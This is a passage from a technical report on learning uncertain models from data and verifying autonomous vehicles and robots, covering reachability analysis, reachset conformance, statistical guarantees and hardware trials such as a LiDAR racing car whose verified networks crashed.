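For the rover, pooling alone gives no guarantee, but the second simplification gives a useful one from the same data. The second simplification adds little time, raising the total on the larger rover model from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. The third simplification gave slightly tighter results for the aircraft but didn't finish within two hours on any of the rover models. The box was unreliable, and in a model of customer engagement it gave an expected cost of between 17 and 5,422, compared with 38 to 49 for pooling alone.

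In a second set of tests, the system used the bounds to decide where to explore next. The tightest method needed up to ten times fewer runs than pooling to reach the same guarantee.

These gains depend on the formulas being correct, which the data can partly test. Suppose the rover reaches site C and the counts there give a range of 0.70 to 0.74. No pair of reliabilities fits all three sites, so the region is empty. If the formulas are correct, the probability of an empty region is at most the allowed error. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the model and fall back on the original ranges.

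Pooling can hide the same kind of mistake. Suppose the drone's gust probability is 0.45 in the first state and 0.35 in the second, and the engineers record equally many seconds in both. The pooled estimate is 0.4, which gives a crash probability of 0.168, while the true one is 0.45 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.205. Identical formulas share one pooled range, so there are no separate ranges to reveal the error. Engineers who aren't sure that two states share a parameter should compare the separate ranges before pooling the data.

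### Starting from earlier knowledge

A team that has flown similar drones elsewhere knows something about gusts before the first trial. Bayesian learning states this knowledge as a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the counts. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the usual form for Markov models. The prior consists of a best guess p₀ and a strength n₀, which is the number of trials that the guess is worth. After n real trials with an observed share p̂, the estimate is

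(n₀ · p₀ + n · p̂) / (n₀ + n)

A good prior reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose earlier flights justify a prior guess of 0.4 for p, with the weight of 4,000 trials. If gusts then occur in 40% of 1,000 new trials, the 95% range for p ends at 0.414, and the drone passes. Without the prior, the same 1,000 trials are not enough for it to pass.

A bad prior can lead engineers to approve an unsafe system. Suppose p is really 0.42, so the crash probability is 0.1705, just above the limit. The engineers take their prior from a calmer town, with a guess of 0.3 weighted as 500 trials. After 1,000 trials, 42% of them with gusts, the estimate is 0.38 and the 95% range ends at 0.405. The worst crash probability in that range is 0.1686, which is under the limit, so the drone passes, although it would have failed on the counts alone.

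One protection against a badly chosen prior is to calculate with many priors at once. Suppose engineers use every guess from 0.3 to 0.5 for the probability of a gust, and give each guess the weight of 500 trials. If gusts occur in 40% of 1,000 trials, the estimates range from 0.367 to 0.433. If they occur in 40% of 10,000 trials, the estimates range from 0.395 to 0.405. The range is wide while the estimates depend mostly on the engineers' opinions, and it narrows as data accumulate.

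Bayesian inference gives a distribution over models, which the sampling methods in the previous section need. If all values of p are equally likely beforehand and gusts occur in 40% of 1,000 trials, there is an 84% probability that p is low enough to meet the limit of 0.17.

Gerasimou and Zhao argue that experts find it hard to guess individual transition probabilities but know more about what they can observe directly. In their example, experts know from about 200 missions that a fruit-picking robot succeeds 80% of the time and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody has recorded its energy use. Their program, EPIK, searches for distributions over the transition probabilities that reproduce the known success rate and time, then uses them to predict the energy use. The robot model has three unknown probabilities, which two averages aren't enough to determine, so very different combinations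 may fit equally well and still give different energy predictions. EPIK therefore returns a set of candidate solutions instead of one.

### Sets of models from recorded motion

Counts don't help with continuous motion, where each record consists of a state, a command and the state that followed. Suppose the boat from the section on continuous motion keeps an unknown fraction *a* of its speed each second, and waves change the speed by at most 0.2 m/s. In one record, it slows from 10 to 8.1 m/s, so 10*a* is between 7.9 and 8.3, and *a* is between 0.79 and 0.83. In another, it slows from 5 to 3.9 m/s, which puts *a* between 0.74 and 0.82. Only values from 0.79 to 0.82 fit both records.

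With several state variables, a becomes a matrix, and the records restrict all its entries together. Amr Alanwar and others developed a method that encloses all the matrices consistent with the records in a matrix zonotope, a zonotope whose center and directions are matrices. The program then computes the next reachable set using all the matrices in this zonotope. If the true matrix is among them, the result contains the true reachable set.

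The original method needs experiments recorded in advance. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar, 2025) instead updates the set of matrices with every new measurement, so the set can follow a system that changes slowly. At each step, the update enlarges the part of the set that comes from older data by a small factor, to allow for changes since then. The set may no longer contain the true matrix if the factor is too small, and can grow without limit if it is too large.

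Their proof rests on three assumptions, and the boat illustrates each of them:

1. The engineers know how large the disturbances can be. With a bound of 0.05 m/s instead of 0.2, the first record would put a between 0.805 and 0.815, the second between 0.77 and 0.79, and no value would fit both. With a bound of 1 m/s, the range would be 0.71 to 0.91, which is probably too wide to be useful.
2. The records are varied enough. A boat that is standing still provides no information about a.
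3. The system changes at a limited rate. If a can change by 0.01 per second, then the range of 0.79 to 0.82 becomes 0.69 to 0.92 for a prediction ten seconds ahead.

For the third assumption, Naderi and colleagues suggest that a slowly varying system changes so little over a short prediction that the changes can be left out. Leaving out these changes keeps the sets small, but the proof then does not cover any change that does occur.

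A fixed bound on disturbances must also cover the largest one that could ever occur, so the sets are often far too wide. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (Modares, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each disturbance as the sum of a bounded part and a normally distributed part, and treats past and future disturbances separately. The waves in the boat's records are past disturbances. Once a is known to lie between 0.79 and 0.82, the wave in the second record must have slowed the boat by between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s. The method calculates such limits for every past disturbance and uses them to narrow both the set of matrices and the range expected for future disturbances. The resulting reachable sets are guaranteed only with high probability.

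### Enlarging a model until it covers the recordings

The methods above assume that the equations have the right form, for instance that the boat's next speed is proportional to its current one. Reachset conformance drops this assumption. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains every behaviour of the real system, for every allowed starting state and command. In practice, engineers can only require that the set contain every recorded behaviour.

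In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) build such a model by adding uncertain terms at chosen places in an ordinary model's equations. They then use an optimization program to find the smallest ranges for these terms that cover all the recordings. For the boat, the ordinary model could be "next speed = 0.8 × speed". It predicts 8.0 and 4.0 m/s for the two records, but the boat reached 8.1 and 3.9 m/s, so an added term between −0.1 and 0.1 m/s covers both.

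The method can cover effects that the modellers never thought of, as long as the recordings contain them. For example, the half-second brake delay in the section on wrong models would show up in any recorded stop, so the ranges would have to be wide enough to cover it.

The researchers tested the approach on a car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight braking runs of 1.5 seconds, using the same disk and pad but at different temperatures and with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. Ordinary models fitted to each run had clearly different parameters, and a single model fitted to six of the runs predicted them much less accurately than the individual models did. After the researchers added uncertain terms to the single model, its reachable sets enclosed those six runs and the two they had held back.

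They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a supplier might do in a late software update. The old model no longer covered the pressure between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. They enlarged the ranges with data from a single new run instead of starting again. For changes that nobody has measured yet, they suggest enlarging the ranges by an engineer's estimate, though they note that this gives no statistical guarantee.

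A model is reachset-conformant if its set of possible outputs contains every output of the real system. If each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, connecting the models gives a conformant model of the whole system. In a brake, for example, a hydraulic unit produces pressure, and friction turns the pressure into braking torque. The pressure model's set contains the real pressure, so the friction model's inputs include the real pressure, and its set of torques contains the real torque. The same argument works for parts that run in parallel, and for feedback loops if each input depends only on earlier outputs. The teams that build the parts can therefore test them separately. With five parts in four variants each, they test 20 part models instead of 1,024 complete systems.

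Lützow and colleagues modelled the brake's hydraulic unit with a small neural network, as if its workings were unknown, and connected it to the friction model. The combined model predicted a wider range of torques than the model of the whole brake, because the ranges of the two parts had not been fitted together.

### Behaviour that nobody recorded

A range that is too narrow may leave out the real system, while one that is too wide contains models so bad that every check fails, as with the rover, where pooling alone couldn't guarantee any success. More data reduces both problems, but Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that finite data can't capture everything a system might do. They sort the available guarantees by how they extend from recorded to unrecorded behaviour.

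Some guarantees rely on structure, such as equations known to be linear. Others rely on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the current one. Suppose that changing the boat's speed by 1 m/s changes its next speed by at most 1 m/s. If waves change the speed by at most 0.2 m/s, the two records at 5 and 10 m/s imply that a boat at 7.5 m/s will slow to between 5.4 and 6.6 m/s, not counting the effect of any new wave. This guarantee depends on the constant being correct, and the constant often has to be estimated from data too.

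Statistical guarantees need neither, but they hold only with a certain probability, and only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. For reachset conformance, Lützow and colleagues prove that, averaged over the possible recordings, the model covers a new run with probability at least

1 − (number of fitted ranges) / (number of recorded runs + 1)

The brake model had six fitted ranges and six recorded runs, so the guaranteed coverage is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Guaranteeing 99% coverage would take 599 runs. The model combining the neural network with friction has 21 ranges and eight runs, and the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs and more varied commands. For a system with several parts, the parts' probabilities of a miss add up, so two parts with 99% coverage each give at least 98%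 for the whole.

The two held-out runs are weak evidence that the model covers new runs, since a model that covers only 22% of new runs would still cover both about one time in twenty. Both were also dry runs, while the six used for fitting included the wet and corroded ones. Holding out a wet or corroded run would have been a harder test.

All eight runs also used the same pressure command of 54 bar. The optimization program put most of the uncertainty into the pressure response and a fixed torque error, and none into friction. This makes little difference at 54 bar, but at twice the pressure, a wrong friction value causes twice the torque error, while the fixed error stays the same size. The model may therefore underestimate the uncertainty in harder braking, although it covers every recorded run.

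For systems with random motion and unknown equations, the amount of data needed can become the main obstacle. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the distribution of the next state directly from samples, without assuming a shape for the noise, and build an interval MDP from it. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of state variables. Halving the error takes 32 times as many samples with two state variables and 512 times as many with six, compared with four times as many for a single probability estimated from counts. The result is asymptotic, so it does not guarantee a particular accuracy for a given data set.

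Another answer is to keep learning while the system operates, as Naderi and colleagues do. But if engineers recompute a 95% range every hour and stop as soon as the drone passes, each hour gives an unsafe drone another chance to pass by luck, and the overall error rises far above 5%. One remedy is to allow the first check half of the total error, the second a sixth, and the k-th a share of 1/(k(k+1)). These shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. By the hundredth check, a Hoeffding range of the same width needs about 3.5 times as many trials as it would for a single check.

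In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) update a model during operation when a system leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. Their example is a simulated autonomous ship among crewed vessels, modelled as a Markov chain in which each state is a traffic situation, such as "few small vessels, short time to collision". The ship updates the transition probabilities from what it observes and rechecks the chain with PRISM. If a requirement fails, it marks the most dangerous situation as one where it must stop and repeats the check, up to four times. In 20 variants with random disturbances, this restored compliance with the requirements in 14, while a fixed controller violated them in all 20.

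The requirements were loose, though, since the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to stay below 0.95. The model also assumes that a ship that stops in a dangerous situation is safe there, and the recorded transitions don't test this assumption.

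## Trials on real vehicles and robots

The autonomous ship in the last example existed only in simulation, so nobody has tested whether a real ship would be safe if it stopped in a dangerous situation. A few of the systems checked with the methods in this report have run on hardware, but only in small trials. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on what such trials can establish.

The formula for sampled models also applies to independent runs of a real robot. If a robot fails in 1% of its runs, the probability that 300 runs all succeed is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. So 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. They don't show that the rate is much lower, because a robot that fails in 0.1% of its runs still has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

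| Runs, all successful | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

One failure among the 300 runs raises the bound to 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the engineers need 473 runs in total with no second failure. The runs must also resemble later use, since 300 runs on one dry afternoon don't show how the system performs in rain. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". The remark is slightly too strict for frequent failures but accurate for rare ones.

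### Checking each manoeuvre while the car drives

Every traffic situation is different, so engineers can't verify them all in advance. Online verification instead checks each planned manoeuvre during the drive. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried this on a Cadillac SRX that Carnegie Mellon University had converted for automated driving. The method has three steps:

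1. The planner proposes a manoeuvre that ends with the car braking to a stop in a safe place.
2. While the car follows its previous plan, a computer calculates the car's reachable set along the new plan and all the places that other road users could occupy at each moment.
3. If the two never overlap and the car stays on the road, it switches to the new plan. Otherwise it keeps to the previous one, which also ends in a stop.

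The car therefore always has a plan that passed the check. The car's reachable set covers position errors of up to 6 cm, other measurement errors, and disturbances from rough tarmac that may change arbitrarily within fixed limits. The model uses exact values for the car's mass and tyre stiffness. *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models for the Safety Verification*, an earlier paper by Althoff and Dolan, also allowed for an uncertain friction coefficient.

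The check assumes that other drivers accelerate, brake and steer at no more than 7 m/s², never reverse, stay within 120% of the speed limit and keep to their side of the road. If the sensors detect someone breaking a traffic rule, the computer no longer applies that rule to them. Without these rules, an oncoming car could be almost anywhere on the road within seconds, and hardly any manoeuvre in traffic would pass the check. The resulting guarantee, called legal safety, is that the car doesn't cause a crash, although somebody else may. For example, if an oncoming car is about to pass 1.5 m away and swerves at 7 m/s², it closes the gap in 0.65 seconds.

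The trial took place on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. The car changed lanes and back at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The obstacle and the other cars were virtual, to avoid a real crash in case of a failure. In one scene, the manoeuvre passed the check. In another, an oncoming car started 25 m closer and the manoeuvre failed the check, so the car kept its earlier plan of stopping behind the obstacle. In a third, the oncoming car left its lane halfway through the manoeuvre, and the check showed that the automated car could stop before a collision.

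Althoff and Dolan plotted the recorded runs over the computed sets and report no run that left them. These runs support the assumed ranges less strongly than separate recordings would, because Althoff and Dolan also used them to choose the set of starting states. The sideways acceleration never exceeded 2 m/s², about half of what tyres can deliver at a friction coefficient of 0.4, so the runs did not test the limits of grip. Althoff and Dolan left validating the disturbance range with extensive drives to future work.

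The limits on sensor noise can also be exceeded. For position and heading they are three standard deviations, which a normally distributed error exceeds about once in 370 readings. If the sensors give 100 independent readings per second, the two position errors and the heading error all stay within their limits for 7.5 seconds in only about one run in 400, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to most runs. This probably matters little in practice, because the reachable set allows for errors that stay at their limits for the whole run, which is much worse than occasionally exceeding them.

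Checking the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds on a laptop, during which the car travels 31.5 m. That is fast enough for a planned lane change, but if a child steps into the street, Althoff and Dolan estimate that the result is needed within about 0.1 seconds. They therefore proposed verifying typical evasive manoeuvres beforehand and storing the results. The computing time also varies with the number of road users, so Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a quick, cautious check and refine it if there is time.

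In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a safety layer for existing motion planners that supplies a fallback manoeuvre in critical situations. They demonstrated it on urban situations recorded in real traffic, so the other road users behaved realistically but could not react to the automated car.

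Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, argue that checks of this kind often overestimate the risk and make cars drive too cautiously. They trained a neural network to approximate more exact calculations of the reachable set and tested it in simulation. The network is faster, but its output may leave out states that the car can reach, so passing this check does not prove that the car is safe.

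### A verified racing car that hit the walls

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used a one-tenth-scale racing car. A neural network steers it down a hallway and round a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They trained 12 networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. For each network, they tried to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, from any starting point in a strip 20 cm wide.

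The models in this study differed only in their starting positions. Each physical parameter had a single measured value, and the LiDAR model always returned the exact distance to the wall. The networks used 21 of the sensor's 1,081 beams, and the verification program could handle about 40. To keep the over-approximation small, the program divided the strip of starting positions into pieces and checked each one separately. For one network, it checked 100 pieces at an average of 69 minutes each, or nearly five days of computing.

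The proof succeeded for 7 of the 12 networks. The researchers then drove every network 10 times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and 10 times with the hallway unchanged. Sorted by the outcome of the verification, the numbers of safe runs are:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified in pieces of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
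| 2 verified only in pieces of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The proofs ruled out crashes, but they did not hold for the real car. With the surfaces covered, the verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs, about as often as the unverified ones. In the unchanged hallway, one verified network crashed in every run.

The crashes happened because the LiDAR reports open space where there is a wall when a laser beam bounces off a shiny surface. As with Schiaparelli's parachute, the model left out an effect, so a wider range of starting positions would not have revealed the problem. Ivanov and colleagues got similar crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the corner. The network that had crashed every time in the unchanged hallway was safe in 24% of these simulations, while two of the TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers could not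 train a network that coped reliably with missing beams.

The five networks verified in larger pieces did far better in the unchanged hallway than the two that needed smaller ones. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its input. But all five were trained with TD3, and the one TD3 network without a proof was safe in 9 of 10 runs in both settings, so the choice of algorithm explains the result equally well.

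*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that estimates the sensing error from data. The method records how far a system's estimate of its own state is from the truth. It then calculates a limit on this error for each part of the state space, such that a new run stays within all the limits with probability 95%, and computes reachable sets for all errors within the limits. Separate limits suit reflections, which occur only where the sensor faces a shiny wall at certain angles. In a simulated test with a car that estimates its position on a hill from blurred images, 95.2% of 2,000 new runs stayed within the limits. The method could account for reflections in the hallway, but only if the errors were recorded in a hallway with shiny walls.

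### Measuring the gap between simulator and robot

Engineers can also measure how far a model is from the real robot and add that error to the model. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) do this one time step at a time in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They pick a state and a command at random, record where the robot is one step later, and compare this with the model's prediction. They repeat this N times and take the largest difference as the gap. The scenario argument works here as it does for runs without failure, so 300 comparisons give a gap that covers 99% of steps drawn the same way, with 95% confidence. They then add a random error of up to this size to every step of the simulation and test the controller in many random scenarios.

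The method was tested on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory with small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. Both trials used the same simple model of a vehicle that can only drive forwards and turn. The controllers had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and on the Robotarium other robots were also moving at random. Controllers that had passed in simulation performed similarly on the hardware without further tuning, in a wide variety of random scenarios.

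The guarantee for the gap covers only one step at a time. The model of the four-legged robot takes 10 steps per second, so a 30-second run has 300 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the gap, independently of the others, only 4.9% of runs stay within it. If each step's chance is at most 1 in 30,000, at least 99% of runs do. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 90,000 comparisons, or two and a half hours of walking if each lasts a tenth of a second. The sampled states and commands also have to resemble those the controller later produces, and Akella and colleagues expect much of the future work to concern how to sample them.

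The simulated errors are independent from step to step and mostly cancel out, but a real robot may pull to the left at every step. With a gap of 5 mm per step, random sideways errors typically add up to about 5 cm over 300 steps, while a constant pull adds up to 1.5 m. A controller that measures the robot's position can correct much of this drift, but the simulated test does not show how well it handles a constant pull. A reachable set computed with the same gap would cover both cases.

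*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator as a function of the state and the command. It does not measure the gap to a physical robot, so its results apply to hardware only if the simulator is realistic.

An earlier version of their method assumed the simulator gives the same result every time. A controller designed that way for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point, because the simulator includes random variation. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs, so its collision rate from that starting point is below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

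Their theorem guarantees less than this result. It holds with probability 95.95% and covers only the average trajectory, which can be safe even if some runs hit a wall on the left and others a wall on the right. The bound is also very loose, allowing a position error of 11 cm after a hundredth of a second, in which the robot moves at most 1 cm. No steering command could make up for errors that large at every step, so the published bound does not explain why the controller did so well.

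A simulator can also disagree with the written specification of the system. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car in a single highway lane avoids collisions on trips of any length, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The proof exposed inconsistencies between the specification the researchers were given and the simulator that came with it. They tried to fix these but still found many counterexamples, which suggested problems in the environment used to train the neural controller.

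### Neural policies verified before deployment

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a neural policy on a small region of starting states and then test it in randomly drawn simulations. If it fails in any of them, they add the failures to the training set and try again. If it passes, they enlarge the region and repeat. With 99% confidence, the final policy breaks a safety limit or falls short of its guaranteed score in at most 1% of scenarios. By the formula for runs without failure, this guarantee requires 459 successful simulations.

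They applied the method to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor. The regions were 6.14 and 224 times as large, respectively, as those in which a linear controller was proven stable. The quadrotor's figure is larger because it has 12 state variables and the cart has four. In both cases, the region was about 57% longer in each direction on average. Four policies from ordinary reinforcement learning failed the same check on both systems, so the researchers didn't try them on hardware.

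The real cart started 10, 20 and 28 cm from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The linear controller and both neural policies kept the pole up for the full 20 seconds in all six conditions. The policy trained with simulated noise settled within 2 seconds each time, while the one trained without it took 14 to 20 seconds. The real quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. All three controllers completed the course in still air, but the linear one failed when the fan was on. This failure doesn't contradict the controller's proof, which assumed a linear model without wind.

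Policies from the first stage of training had passed the same statistical check on the small initial region, but some failed in later tests. The one without noise could not balance the pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for good performance on hardware. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on more varied scenarios, so the size of the region may not explain the difference. Since the reinforcement learning policies never ran on hardware, the trial also can't show whether the check identifies policies that work there. Ivanov and colleagues could test this because they also drove the unverified networks. Curcio and colleagues don't clearly state how often they repeated each hardware test, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their results.

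Hardware tests can also expose problems with requirements. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm for removing space debris, which must find a place to grip an object and pull it in. Its 20 requirements included avoiding collisions and applying the right force. On a physical testbed, software monitors detected faults the team had deliberately introduced. But the tests also showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

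### Disagreements between checks and runs

The runs with the Cadillac and with the robots of Akella and colleagues agreed with the checks. In the following cases, a check and later runs disagreed, or a check did not cover the conditions of the later test:

| Case | Result of the check | Result of the runs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, verified networks | Proof of no crash | Crashes, even with surfaces covered | Model had no reflections |
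| Racing car, unverified networks | No proof | Mostly safe with surfaces covered | Failure to find a proof does not show danger |
| First TurtleBot controller | Gap bound, no collisions expected | Collisions in 4.4% of simulated runs | Bound ignored random variation |
| Linear quadrotor controller | Stability proof | Failure in the fan's wind | Wind outside the family |
| First-stage neural policies | At most 1% violations | Failure in later tests | Certificate covered only a small region in one simulator |
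| Debris-removal arm | Requirements satisfied in simulation | Problems on the testbed | Simulation lacked hardware limits |

A failed run is stronger evidence than a successful one. If at most 1% of scenarios lead to failure, each run has at most a 1% chance of failing, so a failure in the first few runs is strong evidence that the real conditions differ from the sampled ones. If a system crashes despite a correct proof of safety, at least one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. Even 300 runs without a failure leave room for a failure rate of nearly 1%.

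Engineers learn more from test runs if they also check the proof's assumptions. The 27 runs in Pittsburgh lasted 7.5 seconds each, so estimating the disturbance 100 times per second would give 20,250 checks of whether it stayed in its assumed range. If every check passed and all were independent, the disturbance would leave its range at most 0.015% of the time, with 95% confidence. With the same confidence, 27 runs without a crash show only that the crash rate is at most 10.5% per run. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring estimates are not independent, but a disturbance can leave its range many times before it causes a crash.

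Althoff and Dolan propose using test drives in this way and enlarging the range whenever an estimated disturbance falls outside it. Like reachset conformance, this covers only what happens during the drives, so if none of them crosses a patch of ice, the range will not allow for one.
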